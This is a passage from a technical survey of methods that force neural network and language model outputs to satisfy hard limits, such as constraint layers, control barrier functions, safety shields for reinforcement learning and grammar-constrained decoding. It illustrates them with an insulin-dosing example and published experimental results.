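HardNet-Aff, CAffNet and the soft-radial layer for linear limits finish after a fixed number of operations, and if their assumptions hold, every output meets the limits. Πnet repeats a correction, and its theorem describes the result it would approach if it ran forever. Because a running system has to stop, Πnet's inequalities may hold only approximately, though its equalities (here T = m + b) hold at every pass. With linear limits, each further decimal place of accuracy takes roughly the same number of extra passes. For other convex sets, the known general rate is much slower, and ten times the accuracy can take ten times as many passes.

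In DC3, which Donti, Rolnick and Kolter published in 2021, the network predicts some of the outputs and the layer solves the equality constraints for the rest. The layer then repeatedly takes small steps to reduce any inequality violations. According to Min and Azizan, these steps are guaranteed to eliminate the violations in the limit only when the constraints are linear, and the result is sensitive to the number and size of the steps. On problems with 1,000 variables, Grontas and colleagues found that DC3's training diverged with the default settings. It learned only after they cut the correction step size to 10⁻⁸.

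Nonlinear limits usually require iteration, because no general formula gives the nearest acceptable point. Suppose one output y must satisfy y² ≤ 6 and its raw value is 4. A layer can replace the curve y² with its tangent at 4 and find where the tangent equals 6, which gives 2.75. Repeating the step from each new value gives 2.466 and then 2.4495. The squares of the unrounded values are 7.56, 6.08 and 6.0003, so the output quickly approaches the limit but stays slightly above it.

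HardNet++ applies this idea to many limits at once. Goertzen and colleagues found that plain HardNet steps can stall because each step moves parallel to the boundaries of the limits already satisfied. When those boundaries are curved, that direction may never reach the feasible set. Their layer adds a damping term that lets steps deviate slightly from parallel. They prove that the violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step if the damping is strong enough and the limits meet certain conditions, including that wherever a limit is broken, some small move reduces the violation.

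HardNet++ tests the layer on planning ten steps of a vehicle's motion, with 50 variables and 80 constraints. After 500 correction steps, the average violation of the motion equations was 0.0013, but the largest was 0.058. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees that violations eventually fall below any chosen tolerance, but not that they do so within 500 steps. DC3 satisfied the motion equations exactly because it solves them directly, but its largest violation of the obstacle limit was 0.066, compared with 0.006 for HardNet++.

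Lastrucci and Schweidtmann make a narrower claim for nonlinear constraints, that their layer satisfies them to within a chosen tolerance if the network's raw prediction is already close enough to a feasible point. That condition may hold for familiar inputs but fail for unfamiliar ones, where a safeguard matters most.

| Layer | Constraints | What holds when the computation stops |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet-Aff | Linear, with independent rows | All limits |
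| CAffNet | Linear, any number | All limits |
| Soft-radial | Convex, with a known interior point | All limits, strictly |
| Πnet | Convex | Equalities; inequalities only approximately |
| DC3 | General | Equalities; inequalities only approximately, with a proof of convergence only for linear limits |
| HardNet++ | General, under regularity conditions | All limits only approximately |
| ENFORCE | Equalities linear in the output | All equalities, after one step |
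| ENFORCE | Nonlinear | Chosen tolerance, if the prediction starts close enough |

### What tolerance and rounding do to a guarantee

The word "all" in that table is correct only in exact arithmetic, and computers store most decimal fractions approximately. In double precision, 0.1 plus 0.2 is slightly more than 0.3, so doses of 0.1 and 0.2 fail a strict comparison with a limit of 0.3. The excess is medically meaningless, but it makes the statement "the total never exceeds the limit" false. An accurate statement therefore includes a tolerance, even for HardNet-Aff.

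Rounding after the layer can push the doses over a limit. If the dispenser handles only whole units and rounds halves up, (3.5, 2.5) becomes (4, 3), a total of 7 for a patient with 6 units left. Rounding down gives (3, 2), which stays within these limits because smaller non-negative doses can't break them. The guarantee covers only the layer's direct output, so any later step that changes the doses must be shown separately to keep them within the limits.

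Layers that stop early also need evidence of how large the remaining violation is. In a small control problem, Grontas and colleagues found that every constraint was satisfied to within 0.001 in 1,000 randomly drawn cases. With no failures in 1,000 independent draws, the failure rate is below 0.3% with 95% confidence, for cases drawn in the same way. This bound on the stopped algorithm is statistical, even though the theorem behind the algorithm covers the worst case.

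Engineers can recover a worst-case claim by tightening the limits slightly and checking the final numbers after all rounding. If the check fails, the system uses its fallback. The claim then depends on a few comparisons that anyone can inspect, and the layer is there to make the fallback rare. But tightening works only for inequalities. If two doses had to add up to exactly 6, there would be no room for a margin, and the specification would have to state how far from 6 is acceptable.

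### Accuracy and speed in experiments

Min and Azizan ran two versions of their function-fitting experiment, which together show when a layer improves accuracy. The training data covered only the middle of the test range in one version and the whole range in the other. The error below is the mean squared distance from the true curve, and the times are for all 401 test points in the version with partial training data.

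| Network | Error, partial data | Error, full data | Largest violation, partial data | Largest violation, full data | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.85 | 0.04 | 3.16 | 0.73 | 0.14 |
| Penalised | 2.36 | 0.05 | 3.70 | 0.69 | 0.15 |
| DC3 | 1.15 | 0.04 | 2.31 | 0.48 | 6.02 |
| HardNet-Aff | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.88 |

With partial data, HardNet's error was less than a tenth of the plain network's, because the limits gave it information about the curve where it had no examples. With data from the whole range, HardNet's error was slightly higher than the others'. However, every other network still broke the limits somewhere, and each one's largest violation was at least 0.48.

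In a second experiment, networks learned to solve optimisation problems with 100 variables, 50 equality constraints and 50 inequality constraints. Among feasible solutions, a lower objective is better. IPOPT, a standard optimisation program, supplies the reference.

| Method | Objective | Largest inequality violation | Largest equality violation | Time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPOPT | −14.28 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1,182 |
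| Plain network | −27.43 | 12.1 | 15.1 | 0.32 |
| Penalised network | −13.13 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| DC3 | −12.57 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 9.61 |
| HardNet-Aff | −14.10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 6.69 |

The plain network's objective value looks excellent only because the network didn't enforce the constraints. HardNet's objective value was within about 1% of IPOPT's, and DC3's was within about 12%. HardNet's layer made each evaluation about 20 times slower than the plain network's and training about 17 times longer, but HardNet was still far faster than IPOPT.

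These problems have 100 outputs and 100 constraint rows, the most rows HardNet allows for that many outputs. Zhao and colleagues chose a similar task with more constraints than outputs. On that task, HardNet violated nearly all the equalities, by up to 0.014, while CAffNet violated none. CAffNet took about 1,298 milliseconds for 1,000 test cases, compared with 1.76 for HardNet. The reduced version of CAffNet took 714 milliseconds and found equally good solutions. Each paper's test suits its own method, but together they show that HardNet is very fast when its rank assumption holds, and that dropping the assumption adds computing time that grows quickly with the number of constraints.

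Grontas and colleagues compared Πnet with DC3 and conventional solvers on problems of the same kind, with up to 1,000 variables and 1,000 constraints. They counted a solution as good if it violated no constraint by more than 0.001 and its objective value was within 5% of the best known. Πnet met this standard comfortably, but DC3's violations on the large problems were too big for practical use. Πnet took 6.3 milliseconds on a single large nonconvex problem, DC3 took 1.6 milliseconds, and IPOPT took about 10 seconds. On a batch of 1,024, Πnet took 0.28 seconds and IPOPT took nearly three hours.

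The speed advantage over solvers depends on the problem. On one small convex problem, Πnet took 5.5 milliseconds, while a conventional solver took 1.9, or 0.6 when it could reuse work from earlier problems. A dosing assistant with two outputs and three limits is an even smaller problem. Any of these methods would be fast enough for a mealtime dose, so the choice there should depend on reliability.

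### What universal approximation promises

Forcing outputs into a set could make a network less capable. For example, a layer that always returned a dose of zero would meet every limit but be useless. Universal approximation theorems address this concern. In their classical form, they state that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded range of inputs, and any positive error, some sufficiently large network stays within that error of the function everywhere in the range. Min and Azizan prove that HardNet-Aff keeps this property for every target function that meets the limits.

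Their proof shows that the layer can increase the distance to such a target by at most a constant factor, 1 + 2‖A⁺‖‖A‖, where ‖A‖ measures how much A can stretch a vector. So if the raw network can get as close as desired, the network with the layer can too. The factor is 3 for a single limit and about 805 for two nearly parallel limits with rows (1, 1) and (1, 1.01). In the second case, the raw network might need to be far more accurate to guarantee the same error.

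HardNet's correction can increase the distance to the right order. Suppose the constraints have rows for the total and the long-acting dose, the right order is (6, 0), and the network proposes (6, 3), which is 3 units away. HardNet returns (3, 3), which is 4.2 units away, while nearest-point projection returns (4.5, 1.5), which is 2.1 units away. Min and Azizan prove that, for a convex feasible set, projecting to the nearest point never increases the distance to an acceptable target.

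The theorem guarantees that a good network exists, but not that training will find it, and it does not specify how large the network must be or how many examples it needs. Zhao and colleagues tested two versions of CAffNet, one with an ordinary feedforward network and one with a transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Both versions have the approximation property, and neither broke a constraint. Yet on the optimisation task the feedforward version reached an average objective of −0.343, close to IPOPT's −0.349, while the transformer version reached only −0.158. The theorem also does not cover targets that break the limits. If doctors sometimes had good reason to exceed the recorded limit, no amount of training would let the network reproduce those orders.

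### Training with the layer or adding it afterwards

A developer can train the network with the layer in place, or train the network first and attach the layer afterward. Attaching it afterward is simpler and leaves a tested network unchanged. For prediction tasks with a convex feasible set, nearest-point projection is also low-risk, since it cannot move an output further from a target inside that set.

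Optimisation tasks are different because moving the best unconstrained output inside the limits may not give the best allowed output. Grontas and colleagues give the example of an objective function that is lowest at y = x + 2, with a limit of y ≤ x. A network trained without the limit learns x + 2, and the layer moves it to x. But the best allowed answer is x − 2, which a network trained with the layer can find.

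On the 100-variable problems, the network trained with the layer ended 0.2% above the best objective after about 8 seconds of training. The network that got the layer only after training ended 2.2% above it, even though it had trained with a penalty for violations. More training reduced the first gap to 0.07% but left the second unchanged. Both networks met the constraints equally well, so adding the layer later did not weaken its guarantee. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, a simulated robot with the layer added after training stayed safe but got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal.

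This suggests training the dosing assistant with the layer if developers can retrain the network. Otherwise, they should check how often the layer changes an order and by how much. A correction from (8, 1) to (6, 0) removes the long-acting dose, and a doctor might have preferred (4, 2).

### How the layer fails

The patient whose record shows 43 units against a limit of 40 has an allowance of −3, so no acceptable order exists. The one-limit formula gives no warning and turns a raw order of (4, 2) into (−0.5, −2.5), which totals −3 as requested. With CAffNet, no candidate passes, and the result depends on how the programmer handled an empty list. Πnet keeps iterating without success, because every pair of doses breaks at least one of the three limits by a unit or more. The soft-radial layer has no anchor to start from, and it would lack one even with an allowance of exactly 0, when the only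 feasible point is (0, 0). Checking that the allowance is non-negative before running the network catches the infeasible case for all four methods.

Wrong bounds are harder to notice because the layer enforces them correctly. If a clerk enters an allowance of 60 instead of 6, the layer passes (8, 1) unchanged and reports zero violation. Zhao and colleagues warn that their guarantee does not ensure that the constraints are complete or that the model of the system is accurate. Logging the size of each correction helps, because a limit that is too tight produces unusually large or frequent corrections and one that is too loose produces unusually few. Comparing the bound with a second source, such as the doctor's original prescription, is more reliable.

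A solver that stops too early leaves a violation that the system can measure directly. The largest violation is worth checking as well as the average, since the two differed by a factor of more than 40 for the motion equations in the HardNet++ test. Grontas and colleagues trained a network with 50 passes per output and then varied the number of passes. Violations fell gradually as the number increased, and with as few as 2 passes the solutions were also of lower quality. If the measured violation exceeds the tolerance, the system can run more passes, then use the fallback if time runs out. The dosing limits also allow a direct repair, which sets any negative dose to zero and then scales both doses down until the total is within the limit. This repair changes Πnet's result after 10 passes from about (6.04, −0.02) to (6, 0).

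## Keeping a sequence of actions safe

The insulin limit depends on only one past quantity, the amount the patient has already taken today. For a vehicle or robot, the safe commands depend on its position and speed, which result from earlier commands. A command that is harmless now can therefore leave it with no safe command a second later. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give the example of a driver who accelerates towards a green light and has too little room to stop when it turns red.

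Suppose a cart can accelerate or brake at up to 5 metres per second squared (m/s²), and a constraint layer keeps every command within that range. At 10 m/s the cart needs 10 metres to stop. If it reaches that speed 8 metres from a wall, it will hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s even under full braking, although every command stayed within the limit. To avoid the crash, the cart would have to brake earlier, and working out when requires a model of the environment, which here consists of the distance to the wall and the formula for stopping distance.

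### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function turns a requirement about the whole future into a limit on the current command. Engineers choose a function h of the system's state x, such as its position and speed, so that every state with h(x) ≥ 0 is safe. Min and Azizan use the standard form, in which the state changes at the rate f(x) + g(x)u. Here f describes how the state changes by itself and g how the command u affects it. The command must satisfy

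∇h(x)ᵀ(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

The left side is the rate at which h changes, and α is a positive constant. The condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as it nears zero. If h starts at or above zero and the condition always holds, h never becomes negative.

Suppose a robot controls its speed v towards a wall, and h is its distance d from the wall. The distance changes at the rate −v, so the condition becomes −v ≥ −αd, or v ≤ αd. With α = 0.5 per second, the robot may drive at up to 5 m/s when it is 10 metres away, but only 2 m/s at 4 metres. A robot that starts 10 metres away and always drives at the limit never reaches the wall. It is 3.7 metres away after 2 seconds and 1.4 metres away after 4.

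The cart's command is an acceleration, which changes the distance only through the speed, so distance alone does not work as the function. A better function subtracts the stopping distance from the distance to the wall, giving h = d − v²/10. Full braking keeps this h constant, so whenever h is at least zero the cart has a command that meets the condition. At 8 m/s and 10 metres from the wall, h is 3.6, and with α = 0.5 the cart must already brake at 3.9 m/s² or harder. For the cart that was doing 10 m/s at 8 metres, h is −2, and no command within its braking range meets the condition.

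### The proof covers the sensed state

The robot computes its speed limit from its sensor's distance reading. If the sensor reads 10 metres when the true distance is 8, the robot may drive at 5 m/s when the limit should be 4. If the sensor keeps overstating the distance by 2 metres, a robot driving at the limit hits the wall at 1 m/s after 3.2 seconds, even though it met the condition on every reading. Engineers who know that the error never exceeds 2 metres can restore the guarantee by subtracting 2 metres from each reading, but a robot with an accurate sensor will then stop 2 metres short of the wall.

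The condition has to hold continuously, so how often the robot updates its speed also matters. If a robot started 10 metres from the wall at 5 m/s and updated its speed only every 3 seconds, it would hit the wall before the first update, because it would need 15 metres of clear space.

The guarantee is therefore that the robot does not hit the wall if the sensed state, the equations of motion and the timing are all accurate enough. In Jackson's terms, these conditions belong to E, the assumptions about the world, and no property of the network can make them true.

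### The barrier condition as a network layer

In any state, the barrier condition is linear in the command, so HardNet-Aff can enforce it as one row of its matrix. Each obstacle adds a row, and the matrix cannot have more rows than the layer has outputs, so a vehicle with two controls can avoid at most two obstacles at a time this way.

Min and Azizan tested the layer on the simulated vehicle steering around two obstacles. They started with a controller designed as if there were no obstacles. The conventional remedy, CBF-QP, solves a small optimisation problem at each moment to find, among the commands that meet the barrier conditions, the one closest to the controller's. The networks instead learned a correction to the controller meant to lower the total penalty over the whole route.

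| Method | Route cost | Largest violation | Mean violation | Test time (ms) | Training time (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBF-QP | 948.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 579.29 | – |
| Plain network | 421.92 | 157.62 | 118.92 | 0.23 | 256 |
| Penalised network | 480.10 | 6.92 | 3.95 | 0.22 | 255 |
| DC3 | 480.21 | 6.86 | 3.88 | 15.71 | 638 |
| HardNet-Aff | 518.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 2.71 | 370 |

The times are for the whole test set, not for one command. The violations are breaches of the barrier condition, added up along the route. This condition is stricter than a ban on touching an obstacle. In the example Min and Azizan plot, the penalised network and DC3 appear to clear both obstacles while breaking the condition.

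HardNet and CBF-QP were the only two methods with no violations, but HardNet had a 45% lower cost and ran about 200 times faster. CBF-QP makes only the smallest safe change to the current command, so it cannot take a larger detour early on to reduce the cost later. However, HardNet's layer used the simulated vehicle's exact equations of motion, so its zero violations are weak evidence that it would keep a real vehicle safe on a wet road.

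### Handing control to a simpler controller

Barrier functions are hard to find for complicated machines. An older alternative is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s. It pairs a complex, high-performing controller with a simple, verified one. A verified switch monitors the system's state and transfers control while the simple controller can still recover. The complex controller can be a neural network with many faults, because the safety argument does not rely on it.

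Shields apply the same idea to reinforcement learning, which trains an agent by trial and error to earn a high total reward. *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) builds on a shield that uses simulation to check whether the agent could recover after an action. That shield predicts the state the proposed action would lead to, then simulates a backup policy from there for a fixed number of steps. If the backup policy reaches a safe resting state, the agent takes its proposed action. Otherwise the backup policy takes over immediately.

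For the cart, the backup is full braking. If the cart is moving at 9 m/s, 10 metres from the wall, and the agent proposes full acceleration for 0.2 seconds, that action would leave it moving at 10 m/s with 8.1 metres left, too close to stop. The shield therefore brakes instead. Braking from 9 m/s takes 8.1 metres, which is less than the 10 metres available. The proof is by induction. If the cart can recover now, it can still recover after any action the shield allows, and after the backup action.

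The backup keeps the agent safe but may prevent it from reaching its goal. For example, a robot may keep stopping in front of an obstacle and trying to go forward again. Banerjee and colleagues therefore added a planner that searches five steps ahead for a recovery that also makes progress. The agent learns from these recoveries, and the original backup acts only if the planner finds none.

The experiments compared both shields with three unshielded learners trained to reduce violations. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) limits violations during each training update, PPO-Lagrangian uses a penalty whose weight adjusts during training, and TD3 received a penalty for each unsafe step. The table gives averages per episode for four of the eight tasks with moving obstacles. The proof rules out violations by the shielded agents, so for them the table gives the number of times the shield intervened.

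| Task | Basic shield: interventions | Planning shield: interventions | CPO: violations | PPO-Lagrangian: violations | TD3: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving obstacles, agent accelerates in any direction | 144.1 | 9.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Two thick rotating gates, same agent | 239.8 | 24.2 | 2.9 | 6.5 | 0.0 |
| Moving obstacles, two-wheeled agent | 144.9 | 105.2 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
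| Two thick rotating gates, two-wheeled agent | 106.2 | 18.4 | 12.1 | 6.9 | 0.2 |

Over all eight tasks, the planning shield stepped in 76% less often than the basic one. TD3's 0.0 does not indicate success, because its average return was −4.1, compared with 13.0 for the planning shield. The learners without shields had learned to avoid the penalties by staying away from both the obstacles and the goal. With the basic shield, most agents in that task never got past the first gate, and their return was −0.9.

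The proof requires a perfect and deterministic model, in which each action has exactly one known result. When the shield intervened, the planner took 0.4 seconds per step, and a car at 20 m/s travels 8 metres in that time. The code was unoptimised Python, so a faster version is plausible.

### Estimating risk from experience

Developers who lack such a model can let the agent learn from its violations. Penalty-based methods deduct from the agent's reward for each one. Lagrangian versions, such as PPO-Lagrangian, raise the deduction while violations exceed a budget and lower it otherwise. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli (2025) write in *PROSH* that such methods can reach a good balance with enough training and tuning but cannot guarantee safety at any time.

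The budget also applies to an average, which can hide a dangerous situation. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026) trained several learners in a wargame simulator with a violation budget of 5%. One penalty-based policy broke a limit in 3.9% of its test missions, but all of those violations fell in one of the five scenarios, where the rate was 19.5%.

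A learned safety critic estimates, from past experience, how much harm an action will lead to, and the system uses that estimate to change what the agent does. Ascari and colleagues trained a critic to judge whole behaviours, such as driving to the next junction. The critic estimates the chance that every step will be safe, so a behaviour with three steps, each with a 90% chance of being safe, scores about 73%. The system multiplies the agent's probability of choosing each behaviour by its score and rescales the results so they add up to 1.

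This adjustment makes dangerous behaviours rarer but does not exclude them. If an agent was equally likely to choose a behaviour that scores 0.9 and a dangerous one that scores 0.1, it will still choose the dangerous one 10% of the time afterwards. In a simulated town, a critic that learned alongside the agent cut violations during training by 87% compared with an agent that had the same behaviours but no shield, and by 83% compared with a Lagrangian version. A critic trained in advance brought violations close to zero. These tests used correct rules and noise-free sensors.

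Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove a bound for a shield that relies on a critic. Their agent starts with a risk budget x₀, and the shield mixes in the action the critic considers safest whenever the agent's plans would exceed what remains. If the critic's estimates of future cost are never wrong by more than Δ, and the initial budget is large enough for the safest policy, the expected total cost is at most

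x₀ + 2Δ/(1 − γ)

where γ, slightly below 1, sets how much later costs count. With γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.1, the extra term is 20, twice the cost limit of 10 in four of their six test tasks. The bound also requires the largest error over all states and actions, including those the agent has never tried, and in a large environment nobody can measure that. Finally, it limits the average cost, so individual runs may exceed it.

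In practice the method did better than the bound suggests. It stayed below the limit throughout training in two of the six tasks and after a short initial period in two more. The results were less clear in the two hardest tasks, in which a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards. In one of these, the only fully safe method was a competing one that earned almost no reward. The Lagrangian methods exceeded the limit in most tasks.

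### Shields whose model comes from data

Probabilistic shields keep an explicit model but allow an action to have several possible results. The model is a Markov decision process, which lists states, actions and the probability of each next state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020) computed the lowest achievable risk after each action and blocked actions much riskier than the safest one available. With their setting δ = 0.5, an action may carry up to twice the lowest risk, so the limit is 2% when the safest action carries a 1% risk and 60% when it carries a 30% risk. They note that the results are only as valid as the model.

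More recent work learns the probabilities from data. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, start from a fixed set of records and put an interval around each estimated probability. For an action that appears N times, the margin on either side is

√(ln(2/δ_T) / 2N)

where δ_T is the permitted chance of error divided by the number of possible transitions. The shield then assumes the worst probabilities inside the intervals. With high confidence, the true model lies within them, so the true risk is no higher than the one the shield calculated.

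The method needs a lot of data. For a model with 1,000 transitions and 90% overall confidence, the margin is about 0.22 after 100 observations and 0.022 after 10,000. If 1% of the observations ended in a crash, the shield has to allow for a crash risk of about 23% in the first case and 3.2% in the second. The data supply only the probabilities, so someone still has to specify which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. Any transition left out has a probability of zero in every calculation.

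Even with correct probabilities, limiting the risk from each state onward does not limit the risk of a whole run. Galesloot and colleagues leave out past risk to keep the computation manageable. Suppose a shield allows any action with a risk of up to 5%, and a robot repeatedly takes a shortcut with a 4% chance of a crash. If it doesn't crash, it can always continue safely. The shield allows each attempt, but over 20 attempts the chance of a crash is 56%.

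In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) update the shield while the agent learns. They compare three ways of estimating the probabilities, and only the one with intervals like those above gives a guarantee from a finite amount of data. Their experiments used a less demanding method without that guarantee by default.

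The shield's effectiveness depended on how far ahead it looked. In one task, the agent chooses between two roads and follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, and the other gives a higher reward but can end in an unsafe state. With a look-ahead of 75 steps or fewer, the final policy was unsafe in 40.1% of episodes, the same rate as with no shield. With a look-ahead of 100 steps or more, the rate was zero, and the reward fell from 9.57 to 5.12.

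In another task, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well. With the learned shield, it was unsafe in 4.0% of episodes and earned 8.27, compared with 4.5% and 19.86 with a shield that had the true probabilities. Without a shield, it was unsafe in 99.2% of episodes. In a task where a simulated aircraft had to avoid another plane, however, the agent was unsafe more often with the learned shield (8.3% of episodes) than without one (7.3%). Brorholt and colleagues explain that the agent found an imperfect route early and gathered most of its data there. The shield then kept it on that route because less familiar ones looked riskier.

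A shield that blocks every unfamiliar action also prevents the agent from collecting the data that would show such an action to be safe. One method therefore lets the agent take a random action, unchecked by the shield, in about 5% of training steps. The guarantee for the finished policy does not cover those steps.

### Enforcing a set and deciding what belongs in it

The air-mission study by Bagci and colleagues shows how an exact layer can depend on a learned judgement. Their system chooses one of 8,640 attack plans, each with its own routes, weapons and timing, or stands down. A plan breaks a limit if fewer than 90% of the crewed aircraft survive, or if any aircraft returns with less than 15% of its fuel or enters closed airspace.

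Bagci and colleagues put the HardNet layer after the network, where it always sets the probability of any plan outside a certified set to zero. Five classifiers trained on simulated missions estimate each plan's risk, and a plan enters the set only if the highest of the five estimates is at or below a threshold. The threshold starts at 5% and is adjusted for each scenario using a later batch of missions. Bagci and colleagues stress that "certified" means a learned screen, "not a formal guarantee".

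With the screen, the recommended plans broke a limit in 16 of 3,000 simulated test missions, compared with 1,325 for a learner without constraints. When the system drew plans at random from the network's probabilities, they broke a limit in 19 of 3,000. The observed rate was at most 5% in all 30 tests, each with 200 missions, and the 95% upper bound was also within 5% in 27 of them.

None of these 6,000 missions entered closed airspace, because the planners could check the strike aircraft's route against a map before take-off and the system excluded every bad route. Survival depends on how the enemy's defences react, which only the classifiers could estimate. The same layer excluded every plan that failed either check. The remaining violations came from plans that the classifiers had wrongly judged safe or that carried a small risk within the permitted 5%.

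The classifiers also excluded good plans. In one scenario, one attack plan broke no limit in 200 test missions, but the system found it in only one of three training runs and always stood down after the other two. Showing with 95% confidence that a plan's violation rate is at most 5% takes 59 missions without a violation. While exploring, the system tried 58 attacks in one of those two runs, 55 of which broke a limit, and 64 in the other, 54 of which did. Each violation paused exploration for about 20 missions, so the system never gathered enough evidence to accept the safe plan. It broke no limit in that scenario after training, but the result would have been the same if no safe plan existed.

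## Constraining generated text with grammars and rules

A language model writes an order for the dispensing software one token at a time, and early tokens limit which ones can come later. Constrained decoding acts as the shield by removing every token that would leave no valid way to finish the text.

### One token at a time

A grammar is a finite set of rules that defines exactly which texts are valid. Li, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification*, define the set of allowed tokens after a text x as

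c(x) = {v : xvy is valid for some continuation y}

Each step of generation then runs as follows:

1. A program called a parser reads the text so far and records its position in the grammar, such as which brackets are open and which field comes next.
2. From that position, the software works out the allowed tokens.
3. It sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking.
4. It divides the remaining probabilities by their sum, so that they add up to 1 again.
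5. It draws a token from these probabilities and adds it to the text. The token that ends the text is allowed only when the text is complete and valid.

In the earlier example, the patient has 6 units left and doses are in whole units. An order might look like {"mealtime": 4, "long_acting": 2}. A format usually limits each field separately, so capping the total requires a grammar written for this allowance, which accepts 28 different orders. After writing a mealtime dose of 4, the model assigns the next token, the long-acting dose, a probability of 0.50 for "3", 0.30 for "2", 0.10 for "1", 0.05 for "0" and 0.05 for everything else combined. The grammar allows only "0", "1" and "2", whose probabilities total 0.45. After renormalising, their probabilities are 0.11, 0.22 and 0.67, respectively.

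Masking cannot change the mealtime dose once the model has written it, so the whole reduction has to come from the last field. This makes the order of the fields a clinical decision. Projection turned raw doses of 5 and 4 units into 3.5 and 2.5, but a masked model that has already written the 5 can add at most 1 unit of long-acting insulin. If the format put the long-acting dose first, the model would write 4 there and could add at most 2 units at mealtime.

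Tokens rarely line up with the words of the grammar. A model might generate the field name "long_acting" as the tokens "long", "_act" and "ing". As Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Parser Already Knows*, the parser advances only when a word or symbol is complete, so the software also has to track progress within the word. Current models have vocabularies of roughly 128,000 to 262,000 tokens, and a simple implementation would test every token at every step.

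The method works with any way of choosing tokens, but it needs the model's probabilities. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that commercial services such as OpenAI's did not supply them. Customers of a closed model therefore depend on the provider to build in the restriction, as OpenAI did in 2024.

### What a valid order guarantees

The guarantee is proved by the same kind of induction as the cart's shield. At the start, some valid order is possible. Each allowed token leaves at least one valid order possible, and the text can end only when it is valid. If the mask is exact, every order that ends this way parses, whatever the prompt or the model's weights. An attacker who controls the prompt can still influence which valid order the model writes.

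The induction does not show that the order will end. Parys, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling*, give the example of a model that keeps opening brackets and never produces a complete text. Most systems also stop generation after a fixed number of tokens, and a truncated order is invalid. Verma (2026) reports in *Inference for Reasoning Models* that, even without a grammar, a limit of 256 tokens cut off 59% of Qwen3-8B's answers to school maths problems, while a limit of 1,024 cut off 0.2%. If the dosing grammar forbids optional spaces, a limit above the length of the longest of its 28 orders can never cut one off. A format with a free-text comment would need a maximum length for the comment.

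Faulty software can also break the guarantee. Li and colleagues tested several masking tools on 1,000 texts in each of three programming languages and on examples for 1,000 JSON schemas (a schema specifies the fields of JSON, the bracketed format used above). Most tools handled more than 99% correctly, but one rejected about a third of the valid database queries. Another tool, Syncode, saves time by examining only the first two grammar symbols in each token, so it accepts some invalid tokens. As with the numerical layers, a final check can recover the guarantee by running an ordinary parser on the finished order and comparing the doses with the limit.

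An order that fits the schema can still contain the wrong doses. Verma tested how enforcing a schema affects both validity and correctness on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark in which a model must choose a software function and fill in its arguments. Enforcement raised the share of valid calls by Qwen3-8B from 84.5% to 100%, but the share of correct calls rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already wrote valid calls every time, and enforcement left their rates of correct calls unchanged at 55.5% and 54.5%.

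When the benchmark's questions called for no function, Mistral-7B still made a call 54% of the time, compared with 8.5% for Qwen3-8B. A grammar that accepts only dose orders would make this error unavoidable, because the model would have no valid way to decline. The dosing grammar should therefore allow a message that refers the patient to the doctor. That message also covers patients whose allowance is below zero.

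### How masking changes the model's choices

Suppose a dose order begins with token A and a referral to the doctor begins with token B. The model assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B. But after A, it nearly always adds a condition such as "only if she has eaten", which the format has no field for. Without a mask, the probability of a valid ending is 0.01 after A and 0.9 after B.

Both tokens are allowed, so masking doesn't change the first choice, and the model produces a dose order 90% of the time. The mask then blocks the condition, and the dispensing software receives an unconditional order that parses. Without a mask, the model would write a valid dose order with probability 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 and a valid referral with probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, so dose orders would make up 0.009/0.099, or about 9%, of valid messages. Masking makes that share about ten times as large.

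*Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) gives the general formula for the model's own distribution over valid texts:

p(v | x, valid) = p(v | x) · h(xv) / h(x)

Here h(x) is the probability that the model, continuing from x without a mask, produces a valid complete text. BEAVER computes bounds on such probabilities. Masking in effect replaces any nonzero h(xv), however small, with 1.

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that masking can distort a language model's output. They asked Mixtral for a string of zeros and ones that ends in 1, and it produced one about 90% of the time. They then used masking to enforce a grammar that accepts only 00000 and five-digit binary strings beginning with 1. Only 30% of the resulting strings ended in 1, because the model often began with 0 and the grammar then forced it to write 00000.

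The distortion at a single step depends on α, the total probability the model gives to the allowed tokens. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) measures this distortion as log(1/α), the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the masked and original probabilities. It is 0.01 when α is 0.99, and 0.80 in the dosing step above, where α was 0.45. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) shows that masking is a projection, because the renormalised distribution is the nearest to the model's, by KL divergence, of all distributions over the allowed tokens. But choosing the nearest distribution at each step does not give the nearest distribution over whole texts, just as making the smallest safe change to each steering command gave the simulated vehicle a poor route.

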